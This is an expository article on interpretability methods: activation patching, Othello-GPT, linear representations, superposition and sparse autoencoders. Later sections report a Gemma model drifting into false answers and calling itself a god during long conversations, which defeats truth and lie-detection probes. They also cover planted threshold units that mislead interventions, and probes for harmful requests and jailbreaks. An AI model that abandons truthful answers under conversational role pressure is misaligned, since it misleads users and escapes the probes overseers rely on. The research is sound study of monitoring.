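1. Run the model on "The keys near the cabinet" and save the activation at "keys" after, say, layer 6.
2. Run it on "The key near the cabinet", and after layer 6 replace the activation at "key" with the saved one.
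3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and compare the scores of "are" and "is".

If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the saved activation carried information that later layers use to choose the verb. If "is" still has the higher probability, later layers may be getting the grammatical number from elsewhere. By layer 6, attention may already have copied it from "key" to later positions, which the patch leaves unchanged.

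*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the altered prompt essentially defines the task under study. If the altered prompt were "The dog near the cabinet", for example, the patch would carry over everything that distinguishes keys from a dog.

Harding's criterion for use requires more than a change in the output. The intervention should make the information about one property less certain and leave other information as it was, and the output should get worse in the way expected from losing information about that property. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the intervention instead produces 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", it has disturbed tense but left intact the information that the subject is singular.

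A single successful patch is therefore weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that restoring the activation restores the behaviour, that removing it destroys the behaviour, and that the effect carries over to new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control.

### Interventions that push activations out of range

An intervention can produce an activation that no text would produce. Suppose the normal activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching single entries will eventually do this for a normal region of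 almost any shape. They also found that three common kinds of intervention move activations outside the normal region in practice.

Some departures from the model's usual activations are harmless because the change doesn't affect later layers. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive, and these may produce the expected answer through a computation the model never performs on real text.

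Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting such routes in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit switches on only above a threshold, set just higher than any value the test prompts produce. The models therefore behave as before on those prompts, but an intervention can push an activation over the threshold. Liu and Chen then switched the planted units off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them.

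They found the problem mainly in distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces the desired answer. Training can select any direction that produces this answer, including one that works through a planted route. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", planted routes accounted for most of the decision in 81% to 100% of the method's successes when the routes pushed individual units outside their normal range.

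Two standard measures of how far a changed activation lies from normal ones did worse than guessing on this task, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. The misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to normal. A better test forces the units in later layers back into their usual ranges and measures how much of the decision disappears. It detected the wrong mechanism with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units had left their ranges, but its AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of values was abnormal.

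It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their normal range. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the verb task did so, but the search in that test excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The danger may be small for ordinary patching, though the available tests could miss the cases that are hardest to detect.

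### Being wrong about the input

Harding's third criterion separates a false representation from no representation at all. In the "waltzes" example, a researcher would change BERT's activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while changing as little else as possible. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. Copying an activation from another sentence wouldn't establish this, because the researcher would have to assume that BERT had represented that sentence correctly.

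Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and the state must play a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The possibility of error is not one of the conditions. Yetman also argues against tying representation to success, since someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will consistently get lost but still has a map.

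Both accounts require a vector to carry information and play a causal role, so they call for mostly the same experiments. Harding's third criterion is most useful for explaining mistakes, because it predicts which changes would correct them.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known test case comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The model has 60 tokens, one for each tile where a player can place a disc. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, without being given the rules or told that there was a board.

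The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games doesn't explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of tiles. Nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%, while nonlinear probes on an untrained copy of the network were wrong on about 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

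In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the probe labels from black, white and empty to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the discs of the player about to move. In their tests, linear probes reached 62% to 75% accuracy with the colour labels, depending on the layer, and about 99% with the new labels from the middle layers on.

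Let *m* be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let *t* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour from these two values. It can still recognise empty tiles. About half the tiles are empty on average, so a probe that identified all of those and guessed the colour of the rest would score roughly 75%, close to the best result for black and white. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two values, so some of the representation's apparent complexity was probably in the probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) uses the case to show that the choice of property can decide whether a representation looks linear.

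None of these probes shows that the model uses the board to choose its moves. To test that, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations over several layers until their probe's prediction for one tile switched colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

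Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer. Adding the "mine" direction for a tile, to change its disc from the opponent's to the current player's, reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, to erase a disc, reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. So the model's later layers respond to the directions that the linear probes found.

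These interventions also produce activations that the model doesn't normally have, especially for the impossible boards. But a hidden route is a less likely explanation here than in a choice between "he" and "she", because it would have to produce the right list of legal moves for each of a thousand altered boards. The experiments also meet Harding's third criterion in spirit, because after the change the model's activations describe a board that doesn't match the game so far, and its moves fit that board.

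The board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the full board right, and this becomes more common towards the end. Perhaps it has a simpler method for nearly full boards. It still uses the board representation late in the game, since interventions on it after move 30 reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

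### Two features for "green"

Such a clean test is rarely possible for language models, because nobody has a complete list of what they should represent. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that look almost the same, both from a second network that breaks the computation of one of Anthropic's models into many sparse features. Both features are active on the same token when the prompt asks for the colour of grass, are usually active in text about green, and directly raise the scores of words related to green.

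Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A did not change it. By the first criterion alone, both features would count as representing green in this prompt, although the model uses only B to answer the question.

Goel and colleagues found the difference by looking at which later features each one affects. Feature A feeds into features for hexadecimal colour codes, like those in web pages, while B feeds into features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". So they asked the model for the hex value of green. This time, suppressing A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A model can use a feature in one task but not in another, which is why Harding defines use relative to a task.

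To see whether these connections help in general, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that changed the answer. The score is (that feature's rank − 1) / (number of features − 1), so 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5.

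| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it favours | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Researchers usually name a feature based on the texts that activate it, but here those texts were barely better than chance for identifying the feature that mattered. Information about later connections helped, but even with all three kinds of information the ranking was far from perfect. The sample was only ten groups, and *Circuits Updates* describes the results as preliminary. For now, the way to find out whether a feature affects an answer is to change the feature and see whether the answer changes.

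### A random network

An untrained transformer with random weights would still almost always produce different activations for different texts, so the activations would preserve nearly all the information in the text. With enough examples, a strong enough probe could decode parts of speech, the sentiment of a review or the state of an Othello board from them. If decodability were enough to make a vector a representation, this network would represent almost everything that can be inferred from its input.

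The untrained Othello-GPT's activations fail the other two criteria. The model mostly picked illegal moves, so removing information about the board from its activations couldn't make it play worse in the expected way. The activations also couldn't misrepresent the board, because no later layer uses any part of them as information about the board.

Interventions also need limits on their complexity, because a powerful map can do the computation itself, just as a strong probe can. Grant and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues, who argue that under certain assumptions a powerful enough nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. Adding one fixed direction, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT, can do much less of the computation.

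Suppose someone freezes the lower layers of the random network and trains only the upper ones. If the upper layers learn to use the information in the random activations, those activations begin to represent properties of the text, even though their values stay the same. Similarly, the fixed binary codes in Bochkov's models were arbitrary, but each came to represent its token because the trained layers responded to it.

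## Concepts as directions in activation space

According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent features such as tense or sentiment as directions in activation space. If that is true, researchers can read a concept from a model with a dot product and change it by adding a vector. In Othello-GPT, for example, adding a fixed direction to the residual stream was enough to turn an opponent's disc into the current player's in the model's representation of the board.

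The idea goes back to the analogies in word2vec. Elhage et al. gave it its modern form in a 2022 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal. They distinguished the requirement that an activation break up into features from the requirement that there be some way to find those features. In a linear representation, finding the features means finding the right directions. Lee et al. counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, but the phrase does not have the same meaning in all of them.

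### Strong, weak and causal forms

In the strong form of the hypothesis, which Lee and colleagues take from a 2024 essay by Smith, networks represent all the features they use as linear directions. A single feature that a model uses but represents differently would refute it. In the weak form, networks represent some features as linear directions. This is almost certainly true, since Othello-GPT alone would satisfy it, and almost impossible to refute, because finding features that are represented differently doesn't contradict it.

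Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give a causal form. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". A linear representation can then mean any of these:

- Subspace: the differences between the two words' vectors point the same way for every pair.
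- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector to an activation changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts as they were.

Park and colleagues prove that these are connected. Let *h* be the final activation and *u*(queen) the unembedding column for "queen". A token's score is the dot product of the two, and softmax turns a difference in scores into a ratio of probabilities:

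log(P(queen) / P(king)) = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

If *u*(woman) − *u*(man) points the same way as *u*(queen) − *u*(king), the same direction measures male versus female for both pairs, though the scale may differ. The subspace property therefore implies the measurement property.

Changing one concept without affecting another may require adding a vector other than the concept's own direction. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the male-to-female direction is (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log ratio of "queen" to "king" by 1, but it also raises the log ratio of French words to their English equivalents by 1, because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Adding (1, −1) instead changes only gender, because its dot product is 1 with the male-to-female direction and 0 with the English-to-French direction.

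Two concepts are "unrelated" here if each can change without the other, which Park and colleagues call being causally separable. Gender and language qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of male or female and English or French. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because a word cannot be translated into both languages at once.

### The causal inner product

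One vector could serve both purposes if the directions of causally separable concepts were perpendicular. Whether they are depends on the coordinates, which training does not determine. Doubling the first entry of every unembedding column and halving the first entry of every final activation would change the angles between the columns, but the dot products between activations and columns would stay the same, and so would the model's probabilities. An ordinary cosine between two unembedding vectors therefore has no guaranteed meaning.

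The causal inner product replaces the ordinary dot product with one under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. In the example above, this means multiplying one of the two vectors by the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) before taking the dot product. The matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 1) is 0, so gender and language are perpendicular. It also turns the vector that measures gender into the vector that changes it. Park and colleagues prove that this holds generally, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

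Nobody can list enough concepts in a real model to find the matrix this way. Park and colleagues instead assume that if you draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This points to the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

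The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing the values.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether concepts correspond to directions in LLaMA-2 7B. It used 27 concepts, 22 of them from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, on which GloVe did badly. For each concept, the paper averaged the differences between the two words' vectors across all word pairs but one, then checked whether the remaining pair pointed the same way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the held-out pairs lined up far better than random pairs of words. The direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. After "Long live the", adding increasing amounts of the male-to-female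 vector made "queen" the most probable token and pushed "king" out of the top five.

Most of the separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, but this is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular, and dividing by the covariance can make them more so. The same objection applies to a follow-up by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 900 concepts, including ones like "animal" that have no natural opposite. The "queen" result is a change in the model's output, so it does not depend on angles in this way.

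All the proofs start from the fact that a token's score is the dot product of an activation with an unembedding column. This is true only of the activation just before the unembedding. An activation from layer 10 still passes through many attention and feed-forward layers, so no single dot product relates it to the output. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers.

Yet in experiments, linear methods work best near the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues cite a study of traits such as sycophancy and refusal in a 28-layer model, where linear probes and added vectors both worked best at layer 15. Researchers have found nonlinear arrangements most often at the last layer, the only layer where the theory predicts linear ones, and nobody has explained the mismatch.

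### More directions than dimensions

A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions that are all perpendicular, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Superposition gets around the limit by letting the directions overlap slightly. In a plane, for example, three directions can stand 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0)

b = (−0.5, 0.87)

c = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text has only feature *a*, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A layer that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If *a* and *b* are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer's output still shows which two are present, but at half strength. With all three present at strength 1, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), and the layer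 can't recover any of them.

Random vectors are usually closer to orthogonal in higher-dimensional spaces. If two unit vectors have entries of ±1/√*d* with random signs, their dot product is a sum of *d* terms, each either 1/*d* or −1/*d*, and most of these cancel. The sum of *d* random signs is typically about √*d* in size, so the cosine between the vectors is typically about √*d* / *d* = 1/√*d* in size. That is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096.

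Interference from many features adds up, but partly cancels. If *k* other features are present at strength 1, their combined effect on one reading is typically about √(*k*/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 other features, this is 0.16, which is small next to a true value of 1. With a million other features, it would be 15.6, and the reading would be useless. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. A model can store a huge number of features, for subjects as different as cooking, tax law and Portuguese grammar, as long as any one text involves few of them.

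Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if all cosines between directions are smaller than μ and at most *k* features are present, at strengths of up to 1, no reading is off by more than *k*μ. Their bound on the overlap of random directions implies that at least e^(*d*μ²/4) directions can fit in *d* dimensions. For μ = 0.1, that is about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192, since doubling the dimensions squares the number. At the same μ, only five features can be present at once if every error is guaranteed to stay below one half, the margin needed to tell a present feature from an absent one.

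Garg and colleagues also distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which people often conflate. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover those strengths. With a nonlinear decoder, the number of dimensions required grows roughly in proportion to *k*, the number of simultaneous features. With linear probes, it grows roughly with *k*², so doubling *k* requires about four times the dimensions. A model could therefore store features as a linear sum that linear probes cannot read accurately. The next layer also cannot read every feature individually, because it computes only one dot product per unit, so it must be doing more than extracting individual features.

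### The case for linearity

"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) argues that training might favour storing features as directions because later layers can use them with little computation. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear step. If an earlier layer has stored a feature as a direction, a unit in the next layer can select it with one dot product, whereas a feature stored in some other way would take more than one step.

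The premise is mostly right, since queries, keys, values and the inputs to feed-forward units are all matrix products of the normalised residual stream. But a model with dozens of layers can use a few of them to compute products and other nonlinear functions. The argument is therefore a reason to expect many linear features, but not to expect that all features are linear. Lee and colleagues call this explanation largely speculative.

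Linear probes provide further evidence. Researchers have used them on several families of models to read the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. Lee and colleagues describe this as evidence about how a representation forms, which leaves open whether the model uses it. Each successful probe also covers only one feature, so even many successes are weak evidence about features nobody has tried.

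Adding a concept's vector to a model's activations often changes the output in the expected way, which is partial evidence that the model uses that direction. But the added vector may push activations outside their normal range, and the model may also represent the concept elsewhere.

Probes and added vectors could also work in a model whose activations are more than a list of concepts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that a plain sum of vectors is the same for 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1. To keep the order, a model has to tie each item to its position. One way is to multiply every entry of the item's vector by every entry of the position's vector, which gives a longer vector for each item, and add these vectors together. Let 1 be (1, 0) and 7 be (0, 1), and let the first and second positions also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The plain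 sum is (1, 1) for both orders. Multiplying before adding gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for "1, 7" and (0, 1, 1, 0) for "7, 1".

Zhang and McCoy fitted a formula of this kind to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the positions. It accounted for over 60% of the variance in the activations at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. Probes and analogies derived from the formula worked about as well as the usual ones. Successful probes are therefore good evidence that a model has some linear structure, but they don't show what that structure is.

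### Circles, spirals and missing relations

Several of the counterexamples that Lee and colleagues collect involve cyclical concepts. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, and so do the months. Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), so no single vector can be added to every day to get the next. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday gives roughly (−1.3, 1.2), which is well outside the circle.

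A linear probe would still identify each day of the week, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six. High accuracy for seven separate probes would not show that the points lie on a circle.

These circles refute the strong form if a direction has to be a single line. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) notes that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace just as a line is. Circular features can therefore still be called linear, but the hypothesis loses its main practical attraction, that one vector is enough to change a concept.

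GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral, and Llama 3 70B represents the chemical elements the same way. A spiral moves along a line as it circles, so a number can be near both its immediate neighbours and the numbers one full turn away.

No one has found a linear form for some relations. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Merullo and colleagues looked for a matrix and a constant that would turn the activation for a subject into the activation for its object, for example "France" into "Paris". In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this worked for relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals. It failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast even though the models had learned both relations well, so a model can learn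 a relation without representing it linearly. The pattern resembles word2vec, whose geometry comes from counts of which words occur together. For transformers, the evidence so far shows only a correlation between how often terms occur together and whether their relation is linear.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

People who use a direction usually assume that it keeps its meaning as the text goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this assumption in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Each question appeared once with "Yes" and once with "No" as the model's answer. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the answer token to separate true answers from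 false ones. With no earlier conversation, the probe cleanly separated the answers to held-out questions.

The margin used to track the probe over time is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false answer, summed over all the questions. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe rates the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

The first test was a three-turn exchange in which the user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every answer. Two examples followed, including one in which the model agreed that the Earth is larger than the sun. By the end of the exchange, the margin was negative. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way, and both results also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. The accuracy of Gemma's answers to general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

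The probe may have detected which answer the situation calls for rather than which answer is true, since the two coincide in ordinary text. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples with their true labels, so that it could not rely on this shortcut.

They then ran Gemma on two longer conversations. One is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new probe still gave a positive margin for general questions throughout both. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin turned negative each time. The model's own answers moved too:

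| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation (%) | Accuracy after the conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| General facts, chakra conversation | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 |
| Chakras | 77.8 | 0 |

The margin also reversed on the chakra questions, where the true answers are harder to dispute than they are for questions about a model's experiences.

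Gemma had not written its side of these conversations, but the result was similar when it wrote its own replies about consciousness. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its own earlier claims about chakras partly reversed the shift in the margin. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations reflect the role the model is currently playing, and see no need to suppose that its underlying knowledge has changed. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so it may grow with model size.

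Interventions were unreliable too. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction just before the answer. Adding it made the model more inclined to say "yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but more inclined to say "no" to questions about chakras after the chakra conversation. It worked as intended after the consciousness conversation.

If a lie-detection probe is fitted to short questions and answers, a good score on held-out short questions is no evidence that it will work at the twentieth turn of a conversation. Retesting the probe at that turn could also miss the problem if the test used general questions, because the probe would still classify those correctly. The test has to use questions on the topic of the conversation, where the right answers may be hardest to establish.

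The study covers only a few conversations, which the researchers chose for being dramatic. It measures activations after the answer is in place, so it cannot show that the truth direction influences what the model says. The researchers also trained their probes only on general questions, either alone or after the opposite-day exchange, and a probe trained on long conversations might find a steadier direction.

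### Making the hypothesis testable

Lee and colleagues argue that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. A claim becomes testable only when it names the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The feature is then linearly represented if there are a matrix *W* and a constant *b* for which the average error on that dataset stays within a stated tolerance ε:

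average of loss(W x + b, correct label) ≤ ε

To claim that the model also uses the representation, a researcher has to name an intervention and show that it changes the output in the corresponding way.

By this standard, the results from Gemma are not contradictory, because they concern two different datasets. Truth is linearly represented for short factual questions, and the same direction fails on questions about chakras at the end of one particular conversation. The drawback is that each result applies only to the model and data tested, so researchers have to start again whenever a new model comes out. The definition also does not explain why a feature is linear in one case and not in another, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

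Yao and colleagues think that even such a claim can be ambiguous, because the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A "direction" may be a vector added to an activation (a steering vector), a set of probe weights, one term in a sum or a whole subspace. Software stores the first two as lists of numbers, but a change of coordinates affects them differently. If the first entry of every activation doubles, a steering vector of (1, 1) has to become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while a probe of (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8. Comparing probes with steering vectors by cosine, as researchers often do, therefore assumes that one set of coordinates is the right one.

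This matters most inside attention. Multiplying all the queries in a head by an invertible matrix, and the keys by its matching inverse, leaves every attention score unchanged but can change the cosine between two keys. Yao and colleagues point to a published method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. The method could discard different tokens in two models that compute exactly the same function. This change of coordinates does not affect the residual stream, so it does not undermine cosines measured there. Yao and colleagues want each study to state which changes of coordinates would leave its conclusion intact. They credit Park and colleagues for specifying their inner product, which gave critics a definite choice to dispute.

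In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) keep the general claim, unlike Lee and colleagues, and derive predictions from it. They assume that a model builds every vector from a few "atomic" features drawn from a very large fixed set. They prove that if these features occur in enough combinations, any smaller set that describes every text exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features. They give the example of someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word for "no sidewalk", and would have been better off with the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk".

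The theory predicts that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, should find many of the same features regardless of their size and training text. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that produce text embeddings. About 70% of the features from autoencoders with 4,096 directions had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 directions. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%. The autoencoders' stability would be surprising if their features were accidents of the method. However, the vectors tested represent whole passages, and the activations of a model that writes text may behave differently.

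## Reading activations through sparse features, neurons and words

Researchers can use a probe to test whether an activation carries a property they already have in mind, but the probe doesn't show what else the activation carries. To find out, they break the activation into smaller parts that they can inspect one by one. Some train a second network to find these parts, while others use the model's own neurons or the words in its vocabulary.

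### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations from one layer of a finished model. Its encoder takes the dot product of the activation *x* with each of a long list of learned vectors (the rows of a matrix *E*), adds a constant to each result and sets the low ones to zero. This leaves a list of strengths, *z*. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction (a column of a matrix *D*) and adds up the results:

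z = cutoff(E x + b)

x̂ = D z + c

Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to lower the loss:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × penalty(z)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation x̂ is from the original. The penalty, weighted by λ, grows with the sum of the strengths in older designs and with the number of nonzero strengths in some newer ones, which pushes the network to use only a few directions per token. An autoencoder can have far more directions than the activation has dimensions. One for Google's Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 directions for activations with 3,584 dimensions.

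Superposition gives a reason to hope that the learned directions match the model's own features, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. In the earlier example, three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, stand 120 degrees apart in a plane. An autoencoder that has learned exactly these directions, and sets any dot product below 0.6 to zero, perfectly rebuilds an activation that contains only *a*. If a text has both *a* and *b*, however, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Its dot product with each direction is at most 0.5, so the autoencoder sets all three to zero.

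A fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), would let the autoencoder rebuild this activation perfectly with a single strength. A better encoder could recover *a* and *b* separately, but it would incur the penalty for two strengths instead of one. If *a* and *b* often occur together, the loss is therefore lower with the fourth direction, although the model has no such feature. The fourth direction is like the earlier word "sidewalktree", which combines two things that happen to occur side by side.

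To find out what a learned direction represents, researchers collect the texts that activate it most. Some directions have a clear meaning. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. There are many thousands of directions, too many for people to read all the texts themselves, so a language model writes a description of each direction from its top texts. A model then uses the description to predict how active the direction will be on other texts. The direction's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

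The average of these scores can be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an autoencoder in which most directions each detect one specific pair of adjacent tokens, while a few uninterpretable directions represent everything else. The average score would be excellent, but the directions active on a typical token would be uninterpretable. They recommend weighting each direction's score by how often it is active.

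### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith and colleagues had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 they reported on whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. The hardest test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

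They compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use the whole activation, with probes that could use only a few of the autoencoder's strengths. The ordinary probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.999. They had expected the restricted probes to do better there, since these had less room to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe that used only the best single direction couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 directions could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

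The autoencoder loses some of the information. An ordinary probe trained on its rebuilt activations rather than the originals had an AUROC about 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones.

Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, argues that this result is evidence against using interpretability for classification, but only weak evidence against autoencoders. Even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into readable parts might not produce probes that generalise better, he says, and an ordinary probe is just a classifier if nobody examines its direction. A member of the DeepMind team replied that autoencoders should help with concepts like harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoder had not learned the right concepts.

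The reply also pointed out that the team had changed its mind partly because other groups had reported failures too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes under difficult conditions and found that autoencoders occasionally performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simple methods gave no consistent improvement.

The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues prepare the experiment. One of the directions that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers fixed the data before running the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe. The autoencoder was useful here because nobody had thought to check for question marks, though *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods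 can also catch such flaws.

Marks thinks sparse autoencoders are mainly valuable for removing a known problem without the labelled data normally needed. One example is a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies and relies partly on gender. In an earlier project, Marks and colleagues switched off the autoencoder directions that seemed related to gender, without using any data in which gender did not predict occupation. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concludes that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

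### Neurons as ready-made parts

Each hidden unit in a feed-forward layer is a neuron. It takes the dot product of the normalised residual stream with its input weights. If the result is positive, the layer multiplies the neuron's output vector by it and adds the product to the residual stream. Newer models replace the cutoff at zero with smoother functions, but the layer's output is still a weighted sum of directions, like the output of a sparse autoencoder's decoder.

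Neurons offer a decomposition that needs no training and has no reconstruction error. They are also more plausible as natural units than the residual stream's individual coordinates, which may be arbitrary. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the computation depends on these particular units.

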